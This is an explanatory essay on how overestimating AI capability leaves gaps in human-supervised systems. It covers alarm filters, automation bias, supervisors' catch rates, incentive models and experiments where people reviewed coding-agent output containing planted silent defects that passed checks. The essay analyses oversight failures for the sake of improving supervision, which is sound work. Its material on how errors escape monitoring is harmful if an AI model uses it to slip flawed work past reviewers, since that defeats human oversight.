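# Overestimated AI capability in human-supervised systems and the functional gaps it hides

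## What a functional gap is and how overtrust creates one

In a human-supervised system, an AI or other automation acts or advises, and the people who set it up expect someone to monitor, correct or approve the result. For example, a driver-assistance system steers while a driver watches the road, or a language model drafts a legal brief and a lawyer checks the citations. The arrangement works as long as the machine and the person together cover every function, meaning every piece of work the whole system has to do. One such function is noticing a stopped car ahead, which neither the system nor the driver did in time in the fatal 2024 crashes of Ford cars running the BlueCruise hands-free driving system.

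A functional gap is a function that neither the AI nor the person reliably performs under some conditions of use. A system with such a gap can produce good results for months if those conditions don't arise.

"Functional gap" is a working term, not an established one. *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (2026), a study of software practitioners, uses it differently, to mean the abilities, such as memory and adaptation, that an AI lacks as a teammate. Safety engineers write about functional insufficiencies, and accident investigators write about overreliance or inadequate monitoring. These terms overlap with the idea but don't quite match it.

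### A hospital alarm filter

In a hypothetical ward, twenty patients wear sensors for heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. The monitors raise 70 alarms per patient per day, most of them caused by a loose sensor or a walk to the bathroom. The hospital buys a filter that passes on 5 of the 70 and suppresses the rest, and tells the nurses to oversee the filter.

| Function | Before the filter | With the filter, on paper | When the filter suppresses a real alarm |
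| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect an abnormal reading | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor |
| Judge whether it matters | Nurse | Filter, then nurse | Filter, wrongly |
| Act on it | Nurse | Nurse | Nobody |
| Notice that the filter has failed | Not needed | Nurse | Nobody |

When the hospital bought the filter, it created a new function, because someone now has to notice when the filter fails. The nurse is formally responsible for this, but sees only the alarms that get through and can't tell from them what the filter suppressed. If a patient's breathing slowly worsens overnight and the filter classes the alarms as movement, the patient looks the same from the nursing station as one who is asleep and well.

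Filters of this kind exist, though the one with the most useful numbers follows fixed rules rather than learning. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, ran recorded data from 98 recently discharged patients in Copenhagen through a filter that sends alerts based on how far a reading is from normal and how long it stays there. For example, blood oxygen at or below 92% triggers an alert only after an hour, while blood oxygen at or below 80% triggers one after a minute. The filter cut the median from 74 alerts per patient per day to 5.

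Three of the patients had a serious adverse event during monitoring or within a day of its end. In the 24 hours before those events, the unfiltered system would have raised 17, 22 and 34 alerts, and the filtered one 0, 3 and 8. All three unfiltered counts are well below the typical patient's 74, so the raw alerts may not have been much of a warning either, and the zero is not necessarily a missed warning. Sigvardt and colleagues say that their study cannot show whether the filter preserves signs of real deterioration, and a hospital could not tell from the drop from 74 to 5 alerts alone.

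### Telling the terms apart

Overtrust is an attitude, which *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines as trust that exceeds what the system can do. Distrust falls short of the system's capability, and calibrated trust matches it. The paper also describes functional specificity, which is how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. Suppose the filter handles heart rate well and breathing rate badly. A nurse with one general impression of the filter will overtrust it on breathing, even if that impression is right on average. Current AI makes this kind of overtrust harder to avoid, since its abilities are uneven in ways people do not expect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these abilities "jagged" because leading systems do well on some difficult tasks and fail on simpler ones.

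Overtrust and a functional gap can each occur without the other. If a second nurse examines every patient every two hours regardless of alarms, the first nurse's overtrust may do no harm. There can also be a gap when trust is calibrated, as when a nurse knows that the filter misses things but has no way to see what it suppressed.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or the lack of it, over other available evidence. A nurse makes an error of omission by deciding that a visibly breathless patient is fine because no alarm has sounded, and an error of commission by giving a drug because the screen recommends it, despite contrary evidence in the chart. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Correct computer alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. When the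 software failed to flag a prescribing error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group that had no software. This last result matters most on the ward because it means that an aid that gives no alert can leave people worse off than having no aid.

In automation complacency, the person has stopped looking. For example, a nurse skips the 2 a.m. round because the filter has been right for months, and never sees the breathless patient. Many researchers treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, and it can be hard to tell which one occurred in practice. The remedies differ, however, because better evidence at the bedside doesn't help a nurse who has skipped the round.

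A silent failure, by contrast, happens in the machine. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for cases in which an automated vehicle fails without any explicit alert to the driver, typically because its ability to monitor its own performance has failed as well. Hussain, Large and Harvey similarly define it as a failure in which the vehicle does not detect its reduced capacity and so does not request help. Drivers can at least see the road. In Mole and colleagues' simulator, the car drifted visibly towards the edge of the road, and earlier laboratory studies had found that drivers respond within a second or two when the need to steer is obvious. Staff on the ward have no such visible cue unless somebody walks over to the patient.

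*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that in 19 of them no monitoring alert fired; people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The true share may well be higher, because such a collection can't include incidents that nobody discovered. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 63% as containing some failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In conversations with more than one user turn, that share was 50%. These failures were invisible to someone reading the log, but many of the users simply left, and some of them had surely noticed the problem. When newer models answered a sample of the same queries, they failed much less often, but most of the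 remaining failures were still invisible in the log.

Finally, the out-of-the-loop problem is a loss of ability. People who hand over a task lose track of the situation and, over time, lose some of the skill, so they do badly when they have to take the task back. If the filter goes offline after a year, the nurses face 1,400 alarms a day across the ward. They are out of practice at sorting them and no longer know which patients normally run low on oxygen. They may be slow even if they are fully alert and trust nothing on the screen.

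### Who overestimates

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) saw overtrust in designers and managers as well as in operators. They used "misuse" for operators relying too much on automation, and "abuse" for designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance. In their account, abuse tends to leave the operator with whatever tasks the automation does not cover, and it can also promote misuse.

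The designer decides which functions go to the machine. On the ward, the designer tested the filter on the deteriorations listed in its specification and, after good results, gave it the whole job of judging alarms. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) shows how such a test can mislead. Shin gave four language models 64 short radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a tension pneumothorax, a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always mentioned the dangerous finding when asked to report all significant findings. But when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. A designer who scored only the nodule work-up would have seen nothing wrong. These are no longer the strongest models, and the effect ranged from minimal to complete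 across the seven that Shin tested, with one flagship model largely resisting it. A designer therefore has to test a given model to know whether it has the problem.

The buyer decides how many staff to keep. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (Aagaard, Aasvang and Meyhoff, 2024) reviewed four ward-monitoring products whose makers all advertised AI that learns from past data. Published studies had evaluated algorithms of that type for only two of them. A hospital that believes the advertising might cut a night-shift post, and with it the round on which someone would have seen the breathless patient. Buyers can also change their minds. Qi and Wang recount in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that the payments company Klarna publicised a chatbot that it said could do the work of hundreds of customer-service agents, and later brought human workers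 back.

The supervisor decides how carefully to check the AI's output. Qi and Wang give the example of the attorney in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, whom the court sanctioned for filing AI-generated citations containing fabricated quotations. That attorney could have checked the citations, but supervisors are not always able to check, so the designer's and the buyer's mistakes deserve at least as much attention as the supervisor's.

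### When the supervisor does everything right

The gap remains even if the nurses on the ward follow their instructions exactly, promptly answering each of the 5 alarms per patient, judging it well and recording what they did. No instruction they can carry out would reveal a wrongly suppressed alarm.

The hospital could log suppressed alarms and review a random sample to estimate how often the filter is wrong, though this would rarely catch a wrongly suppressed alarm in time to help the patient. Giving them the full log to read would defeat the filter's purpose, because 1,300 new entries a day, at thirty seconds each, would take nearly eleven hours to read.

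*The generative paradox* (2026) distinguishes between competence, authority, and the practical opportunity to use them, which are often treated as one thing under the phrase "human oversight". Someone who detects an error may lack permission to override the system, and formal authority does not make anyone competent. The ward's nurses have the competence and, let us say, the authority to switch the filter off, but they lack the opportunity. If the hospital still holds them answerable for missed patients, it has also created an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent carries out a task and another answers for the outcome.

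More training or sterner reminders to stay vigilant would not help here. Those measures address complacency, and these nurses are not complacent.

### The opposite error

People also trust reliable systems too little. Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers offered. Parasuraman and Riley call this disuse and trace it mostly to false alarms. Designers who fear missing a dangerous condition set the alarm threshold low without considering how rare the condition is, so nearly every alarm is false.

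Qi and Wang's model provides a common measure for both errors. A worker spends a fixed setup time t₀ on each project. The AI then attempts it and succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale and α is how effectively scale improves success on this kind of task. The worker reviews the output for a time t and, if it is wrong, repairs it with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project fails only if both the AI and the review fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs − t). In C hours the worker completes C/(t + t₀) projects, and chooses t to maximise the expected number of successes. The worker knows s but has to guess α.

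The higher the guess, the less the worker reviews, and review stops altogether once the guessed αs reaches ln(1 + t₀). With t₀ set to 1, that happens when the worker believes the AI is right half the time. Now take an AI that is really right 26% of the time:

| What the worker believes | Review time per project | Successes, compared with an accurate belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right 26% of the time (true) | 0.69 | – |
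| AI is right 50% of the time or more | 0 | about 30% fewer |
| AI is never right | 1.15 | about 4% fewer |

The gap between 30% and 4% depends on the inputs, which are arbitrary. Qi and Wang find that, in general, underestimating the AI slows the gains from a better one, while overestimating it can reverse them. For instance, a worker who always estimates α at twice its true value gets about 11% fewer successes when the AI's real success rate rises from 18% to 30%, because that improvement makes the worker stop reviewing.

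The model understates the harm of overtrust in one respect, because a failed project loses only its own payoff, while a missed deterioration does much more harm than that. But the model also omits one way that distrust does harm. Sigvardt and colleagues note that up to 80–90% of alerts in intensive care require no action, and that staff who hear them all day respond late to the real ones. On such a ward, the monitor detects the deterioration and the alarm sounds, but nobody acts, which is also a functional gap and the one the hospital bought the filter to close.

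## Theory: why supervision fails and why the failure stays hidden

Supervisors miss errors even when they can see everything, unlike the nurses on the ward, who could not see what the filter suppressed. The best-known explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about control-room operators in computer-run industrial processes. It argues that automation leaves people with the hardest cases and takes away the practice they need to handle them.

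### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argues that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can only automate tasks they know how to specify, so operators keep the rest, which she calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". Most of this remaining work is watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after a long spell of watching may overshoot and make it oscillate, as a beginner would. The operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people remember what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it. Operators also need a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge mentions that manual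 operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Good early results can hide these problems. Former manual operators supervised the automated plants of Bainbridge's day, and some people worried that the plants were relying on skills that later generations would not have. A hospital or law firm whose reviewers all trained before AI arrived may be in the same position.

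Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a source for no more than about half an hour when little was happening. The designer therefore adds an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator, yet the operator has to judge whether they are right. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since the operator can at most say whether the result looks acceptable.

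Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. For example, a controller that holds the level in a tank steady will open the inlet valve further as a leak grows. The level stays normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak is large. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need people to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

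*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) puts a version of this last point into a formula. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn and γ the speed at which unused skill decays. If people work through a share h of the cases themselves and approve the rest, they gain skill in proportion to φπh and lose it in proportion to γ(1 − h). Their skill holds steady when h = γ/(φπ + γ), which rises towards 1 as the AI improves. With Bauer's inputs, radiologists whose AI fails in 10% of cases have to work through 92% of all cases themselves to maintain their skill, and software developers whose AI fails in 30% have to work through 75%.

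The inputs are illustrative, and the formula's assumption that people learn only from cases where the AI fails seems too strong. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided and later hears the diagnosis gets some practice whether or not the AI would have been right. If every case a person works counts equally as practice, π drops out and the share becomes γ/(φ + γ). People would still need regular practice, but a better AI would not increase the amount they need.

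Bainbridge states most of the limits of her argument herself. It applies to people who rarely have to step in but must act quickly when they do. Operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice, and where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it. She also thought that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. A lawyer checking citations has time, and looking up a case is not a skill that fades much, so if the lawyer fails to check, the cause is probably something other than time pressure or lost skill.

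Supervising AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little direction, is closer to working in a control room. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than users can meaningfully review them. Agents also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper argues that prolonged use then erodes the judgment that oversight depends on. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so the long-term effect on people who supervise agents is still partly a prediction.

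### Leftover functions and the double bind

Function allocation is the design decision about which functions go to people and which to machines. Researchers in this field call the practice Bainbridge criticised "leftover" allocation. As *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) describes it, designers automate as much as the technology permits and assume that people will pick up the rest.

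The work that automation leaves to people may not be a job that anyone can do well. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, quotes an account of a program that lays out integrated circuits. The program leaves only five wires unconnected, a small share of the total, but the engineer who has to connect them does not know why it placed the other parts where it did and has to rethink the whole layout.

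A person may also be able to do each leftover task separately but not all of them at once. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of air traffic control changing a flight's route. The crew suddenly has to reprogram the automation while answering the controller and finding new charts. Automation usually lowers the average workload, so a designer who looks only at the average will miss these spikes in workload.

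Dividing up the work also creates new work. Feigh and Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which achieves the goal, from teamwork, which coordinates those doing the taskwork. When a pilot flies by hand with an automatic throttle, the throttle's speed changes alter the aircraft's pitch, and the pilot has to compensate. Monitoring the automation is teamwork too. A description of the original job does not include it, because there was no automation to monitor, so a designer who assigns tasks from that description will leave it out. A hospital can therefore buy an alarm filter without deciding how anyone will notice its failures.

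The person who takes on this unplanned work is usually also blamed for the machine's errors, which is an authority-responsibility mismatch. Woods observes that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility. With a machine, they can hand over only authority, because a machine cannot be held responsible. Feigh and Pritchett conclude that organisations often hold machines to a lower standard than human colleagues, by checking only whether the machine can perform its function in expected conditions while leaving a person responsible in all conditions.

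Woods worked through the consequences for a hypothetical expert system. The user gathers the data, the program returns a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user can in principle always override the program, but Woods thought users risk falling into one of two habits. Some reject everything and find grounds for calling the program unreliable. Others accept everything, because they risk too much if an override turns out to be wrong. Woods called this the responsibility/authority double-bind. For users in the second group, the catch rate is zero despite their full formal power to intervene.

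The bind should be less severe if the person can do more than accept or reject the machine's answer. Woods preferred programs that criticise the user's own plan or supply evidence for the user to weigh. Designers can also simulate the work before they build the system, to look for mismatches between authority and responsibility. Woods had reports of the bind from older decision aids and a steel mill, but wrote that researchers knew very little about how well people pick out a machine's wrong answers. Laboratory experiments have since measured this.

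### How weak checking improves the record

If supervision weakens for any of these reasons, one would hope that the organisation's records would show it. They may show an improvement.

Let p be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, and d the catch rate, the share of those errors that the supervisor detects and corrects. Caught errors then make up a fraction pd of all cases, and uncaught errors a fraction p(1 − d). The organisation can only count the caught errors, so the AI's apparent reliability is 1 − pd, while its true reliability is 1 − p. When supervisors check less, d falls and apparent reliability rises.

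Here are some invented numbers for 10,000 cases:

| | AI errors | Caught | Undetected | Observed error rate | Apparent reliability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan: p = 1%, d = 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Reality: p = 5%, d = 40% | 500 | 200 | 300 | 2% | 98% |
| Reality after checking declines: p = 5%, d = 10% | 500 | 50 | 450 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

With a 40% catch rate, the organisation has 30 times as many undetected errors as it planned for. It records an error rate of 2%, about double the plan, which a manager might put down to the usual problems of a new system. If the catch rate drops to 10%, undetected errors rise to 45 times the plan, while the recorded error rate falls below the plan.

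The organisation observes only the product pd, but it needs to know both p and d. An observed error rate of 0.9% fits the plan, but it fits p = 9% and d = 10% equally well, which would leave 810 errors undetected. Someone has to establish the truth about some cases independently. For instance, a reliable second check of 500 randomly chosen finished cases would find on average 0.5 errors under the plan and about 22 under the conditions in the bottom row of the table. Without such a check, experience may not help. Bauer cites work by de Véricourt and Gürkan (2023) showing that a supervisor may never learn whether the machine is better.

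The misleading record can also reduce checking further. In Qi and Wang's example, a worker who correctly believed that the AI was right 26% of the time reviewed each project long enough to repair half of the AI's errors. The AI made errors on 74% of projects, so the worker caught errors on 37%. If the worker then re-estimated the AI's ability from only those caught errors, the AI would appear to be right 63% of the time. Reviewing stops being worthwhile at 50%, so the worker would stop and catch no more errors that could correct the estimate.

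All this assumes that supervisors never change a right answer and that missed errors never come to light later. If one missed error in ten surfaces as a complaint, the organisation learns of 91 errors under the plan and 95 in the bottom row, which are still almost impossible to tell apart. If half of the missed errors surface, the figures are 95 and 275, which is a clear but late warning. The problem is therefore worst where mistakes leave no trace, as when a bank rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid.

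### When the person and the AI fail on the same cases

The catch rate may understate how good the supervisor is, because it covers only cases that the AI gets wrong, and those could be unusually hard for people too.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, an AI is wrong in 5% and a person working alone would be wrong in 10%. We assume that the person works through every case and notices the AI's error whenever their own answer is right.

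- If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the person fails on 10% of the AI's 500 errors, and 50 get through.
- If 300 of the person's 1,000 mistakes fall on cases that the AI also gets wrong, 300 get through. The catch rate is then 40%, and this needs only a moderate correlation between the two sets of mistakes, about 0.38.
- If all 500 of the AI's errors are among the person's 1,000, the person catches nothing.

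Testing the AI and the person separately would give 95% and 90% accuracy every time. Woods raises the same issue in engineering terms. He writes that a user who solves the problem independently and compares answers makes the system redundant, whereas a diverse system might be more reliable. Two identical pumps, for example, protect against a random breakdown but not against a design flaw they share.

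*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models shared information as one source of shared mistakes. In the model, a person and an AI both estimate an unknown quantity using cues, such as test results, from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so counts the shared cues twice, an error economists call correlation neglect.

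One of the paper's examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If the doctor and the AI read the same X-ray in exactly the same way, the second flag adds nothing and the probability is still 6.5%, but a doctor who neglects the correlation will believe it is 83.1%. An all-clear from both is misleading too, because they would both miss 30% of the sick patients, compared with 9% if their readings were independent.

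For the general case, Amin and colleagues measure information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Set the precision of prior knowledge and of the person's own information to 1, as they do in their figures, and call the AI's precision a. The person's expected squared error is then:

- 1/2 without the AI
- 1/(2 + a) + 2λa/(2 + a)² with the AI

The second term in the lower expression is the penalty for overlap. With an AI half as informative as the person (a = 0.5), the error falls from 0.50 to 0.43 if the overlap is 0.2 and rises to 0.53 if the overlap is 0.8. With the higher overlap, the person would do better without seeing the AI's estimate, even though it contains some new information.

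The AI always helps this person when the overlap is below one half, but above that it helps only if a exceeds 2(2λ − 1). For these settings, when the overlap is above 0.75, the pair never outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, however good the AI is. The paper also concludes that a sufficiently capable AI eventually does better alone than with a person who keeps making this mistake.

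I would not be right to treat that last result as a case for removing supervisors in general.

The noise in the model is normally distributed, so the model leaves out the rare cases where a generally excellent AI fails badly, which are the cases supervision is meant to catch.

The model also assumes that people know how accurate each source is and err only by ignoring the overlap, but people make other errors too. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring describes radiologists who both underweighted the AI and double-counted the information they shared with it.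 These two mistakes should partly cancel out when the overlap is high, because an AI that adds little information deserves little weight.

Amin and colleagues expect the overlap in a given field to stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps using the same pool of information. A new sensor or a new source of records would change the overlap. Developers can also reduce it by training the AI to predict what people miss. Moehring notes that a slightly weaker AI with independent information can make a better team.

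### Why rarer errors make checking costlier to motivate

Even a supervisor who can catch errors has to find checking worth the effort. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which an employer has to pay more for careful checking as the AI's errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version.

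In their model the catch rate depends on the worker's effort e, so it becomes d(e), and effort costs the worker c(e). The employer cannot observe effort. In the simplest arrangement, it pays a bonus R for each correct output. An output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − d(e)), so the worker chooses the effort that maximises

R × [1 − p(1 − d(e))] − c(e).

A little more effort raises expected pay by R × p × d′(e) and costs c′(e). The worker stops adding effort when the two are equal, so to get effort e the employer must set the bonus R = c′(e)/(p × d′(e)). Halving the AI's error rate p therefore doubles the bonus required for the same effort.

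For example, suppose d(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, in dollars. Catching 90% of errors then costs the worker about 40 cents of effort per case. To get that effort, the employer has to offer $18 per correct output when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $90 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $900 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer pays this on nearly every case, since nearly every output is correct.

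Few employers would do that. Suppose this one keeps the bonus at $18 while the AI's error rate improves from 5% to 1%. The worker's catch rate drops from 90% to 18%, and undetected errors rise from 50 to 82 per 10,000 cases, even though the AI makes one-fifth as many errors. The worker knows the error rate exactly and has concluded that checking is not worth the effort, so overtrust does not explain the worse output.

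Effort may also stop abruptly as AI reliability rises. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) includes a simple case in which the worker stops making an effort when reliability reaches (β − γ)/β. Here β can be read as the benefit of a unit of effort when the AI fails, and γ as the burden of that effort on the worker. If the benefit is ten times the burden, the worker stops at 90% reliability.

More elaborate pay schemes do not remove the problem as long as pay depends only on whether outputs are correct. Yin and colleagues prove that the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, though possibly much more slowly, on the order of log(1/p) for a risk-neutral worker. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might instead delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

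The result depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them suggests some remedies. The first assumption is that pay cannot be negative. If the employer could fine the worker $90 for each wrong output at p = 1%, the incentive would be the same and the fines would average only 9 cents per case, but few people would accept such a contract. Another assumption is that pay does not depend on who got the answer right. A $90 bounty for each confirmed correction would cost 81 cents per case on average, but the worker would earn one only about once every 111 cases, and someone would have to confirm the corrections.

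Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant errors in a small share of the AI's outputs and pay workers a bonus for fixing them. With errors planted in 5% of tasks, an $18 bonus produces the 90% catch rate at a cost of 81 cents per case, however rare the AI's own errors become. Bainbridge had considered something similar for control rooms and called it a mistake, because operators would stop trusting a computer that failed more often. She mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. Planted errors look more practical for document review or data labelling, where the employer knows the right answer and can discard the planted cases, than for a live process.

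It also helps if the AI's errors are predictable. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, but all of its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of cases. Within that group the error rate is 20%, so a bonus of $4.50 is enough, and the worker doesn't need to check the other cases.

The model assumes that workers care only about money and effort, though most nurses and lawyers also care about missing errors. But professional conscience doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who minds each missed error as much as losing $90 will catch 90% of errors when the AI is wrong 1% of the time. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and they care just as much about each miss, they will catch 9%.

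## Laboratory experiments on supervising automation and AI agents

Organisations rarely know how many errors their supervisors miss, but experimenters can measure this because they plant the errors themselves. The first experiments used simulated cockpits, and researchers now also study people who review the work of AI.

### Complacency in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

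After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. Reviews of the field usually quote detection rates of 33% for the constant group and 82% for the varying group. Some people in the constant group had automation that was unreliable throughout, so a good record can't fully explain the difference. Consistent reliability, whether high or low, seems to have been enough to make people monitor the automation less.

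When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This is somewhat at odds with the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited, in which people's attention drifted because so little was happening. Here, people missed failures when they were busy. This is a problem for designers, since the usual reason to automate a task is to free the operator for other work.

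Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that an operator was complacent. An operator with three tasks has to divide their glances among them, and will miss some failures even if they divide them as well as possible. If a malfunction shows on a gauge for ten seconds and the operator looks at the gauge every thirty, they will catch a third of the malfunctions. Looking more often might make them fly worse. To demonstrate complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often the operator should have looked, and then show that they looked less often.

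*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a model for detecting complacency that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation. The best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was. Applying the model to earlier experimental data gave a mixed result. People with constant, highly reliable automation incurred higher penalties for their monitoring, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. Any such judgment depends on how heavily the model penalizes a missed failure. The same glances may look negligent if a missed engine fault carries a far larger penalty than a few seconds of sloppy steering.

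Parasuraman and Manzey partly conceded the objection in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They use the word complacency only for monitoring that falls below some standard and visibly affects how the system performs. They still conclude that complacency exists, and they attribute it to busy people shifting their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. The studies they reviewed found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

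The malfunction goes unnoticed either way, so for someone looking for functional gaps, the dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If operators are dividing their attention sensibly, telling them to be more vigilant will make them neglect something else, and the designer needs to remove a task or add an alarm.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Someone supervising an AI agent usually receives finished work and has time to review it, so divided glances should matter less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Some did so on purpose, for work that did not matter much. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another had stopped checking until the AI cited an article that did not exist, which the participant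 said "snapped me out of it".

The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it wrote code with a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automated checks. For the third, it wrote code that failed the checks, with a comment explaining what was wrong. The order varied between participants. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

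Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect. An employer would therefore have learned very little from reviewers' confidence ratings about which code to check again.

Few of the misses were complacency in the sense of not looking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each task, from their messages to the agent to the tests they ran, and their counts show where the 43 misses occurred:

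| What the participant did | Defects missed |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. The supplied example, or even a sensible test with a cancelled charge, might not have exposed this. To catch the error, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, notice that the balance was not zero, and understand why that mattered.

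This makes "check the output carefully" a weak instruction. Most of these people did check, but they didn't know where the code might be wrong. If they had written it themselves, they would have had to decide how to handle refunds, but the agent made that decision for them.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to repairing code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others catch it. Those who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 42%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate whether someone had caught a defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator than their confidence, but only when compared with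 how each person usually answered. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it.

The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions did. Their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results, though they were no more likely to do extra checks. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

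The experiment also provides numbers for the misleading record described in the previous section. About half of the code that passed the automated checks was wrong. A company that counted only the defects its programmers fixed would have put the agent's error rate at 20%, making it seem 80% reliable. The recorded error rate would have risen from 14% in the first round to 25% in the second, so the agent would have seemed to get worse when it was the supervision that had improved.

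Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more alert. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). This is weak evidence that one good result is enough to make people less alert again, because the 24 defects came from only 12 people and the 11 from six. If one more of those six had fixed both of their defects, the 9% would have been 27%.

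The 9% is also lower than that explanation predicts. Participants caught 39% of silent defects in rounds where the defect came before the visible failure. If a failure makes people more vigilant and the effect then wears off, the catch rate should fall back to about 39%, with no obvious reason to fall much further. The difference between the two groups did remain after adjustment for task difficulty, and a test that allowed for repeated results from the same person gave p = 0.046. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive, which seems right. Participants caught 40% of all silent defects that came after a visible failure, so the failure had no overall effect.

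### A larger experiment on checking AI suggestions

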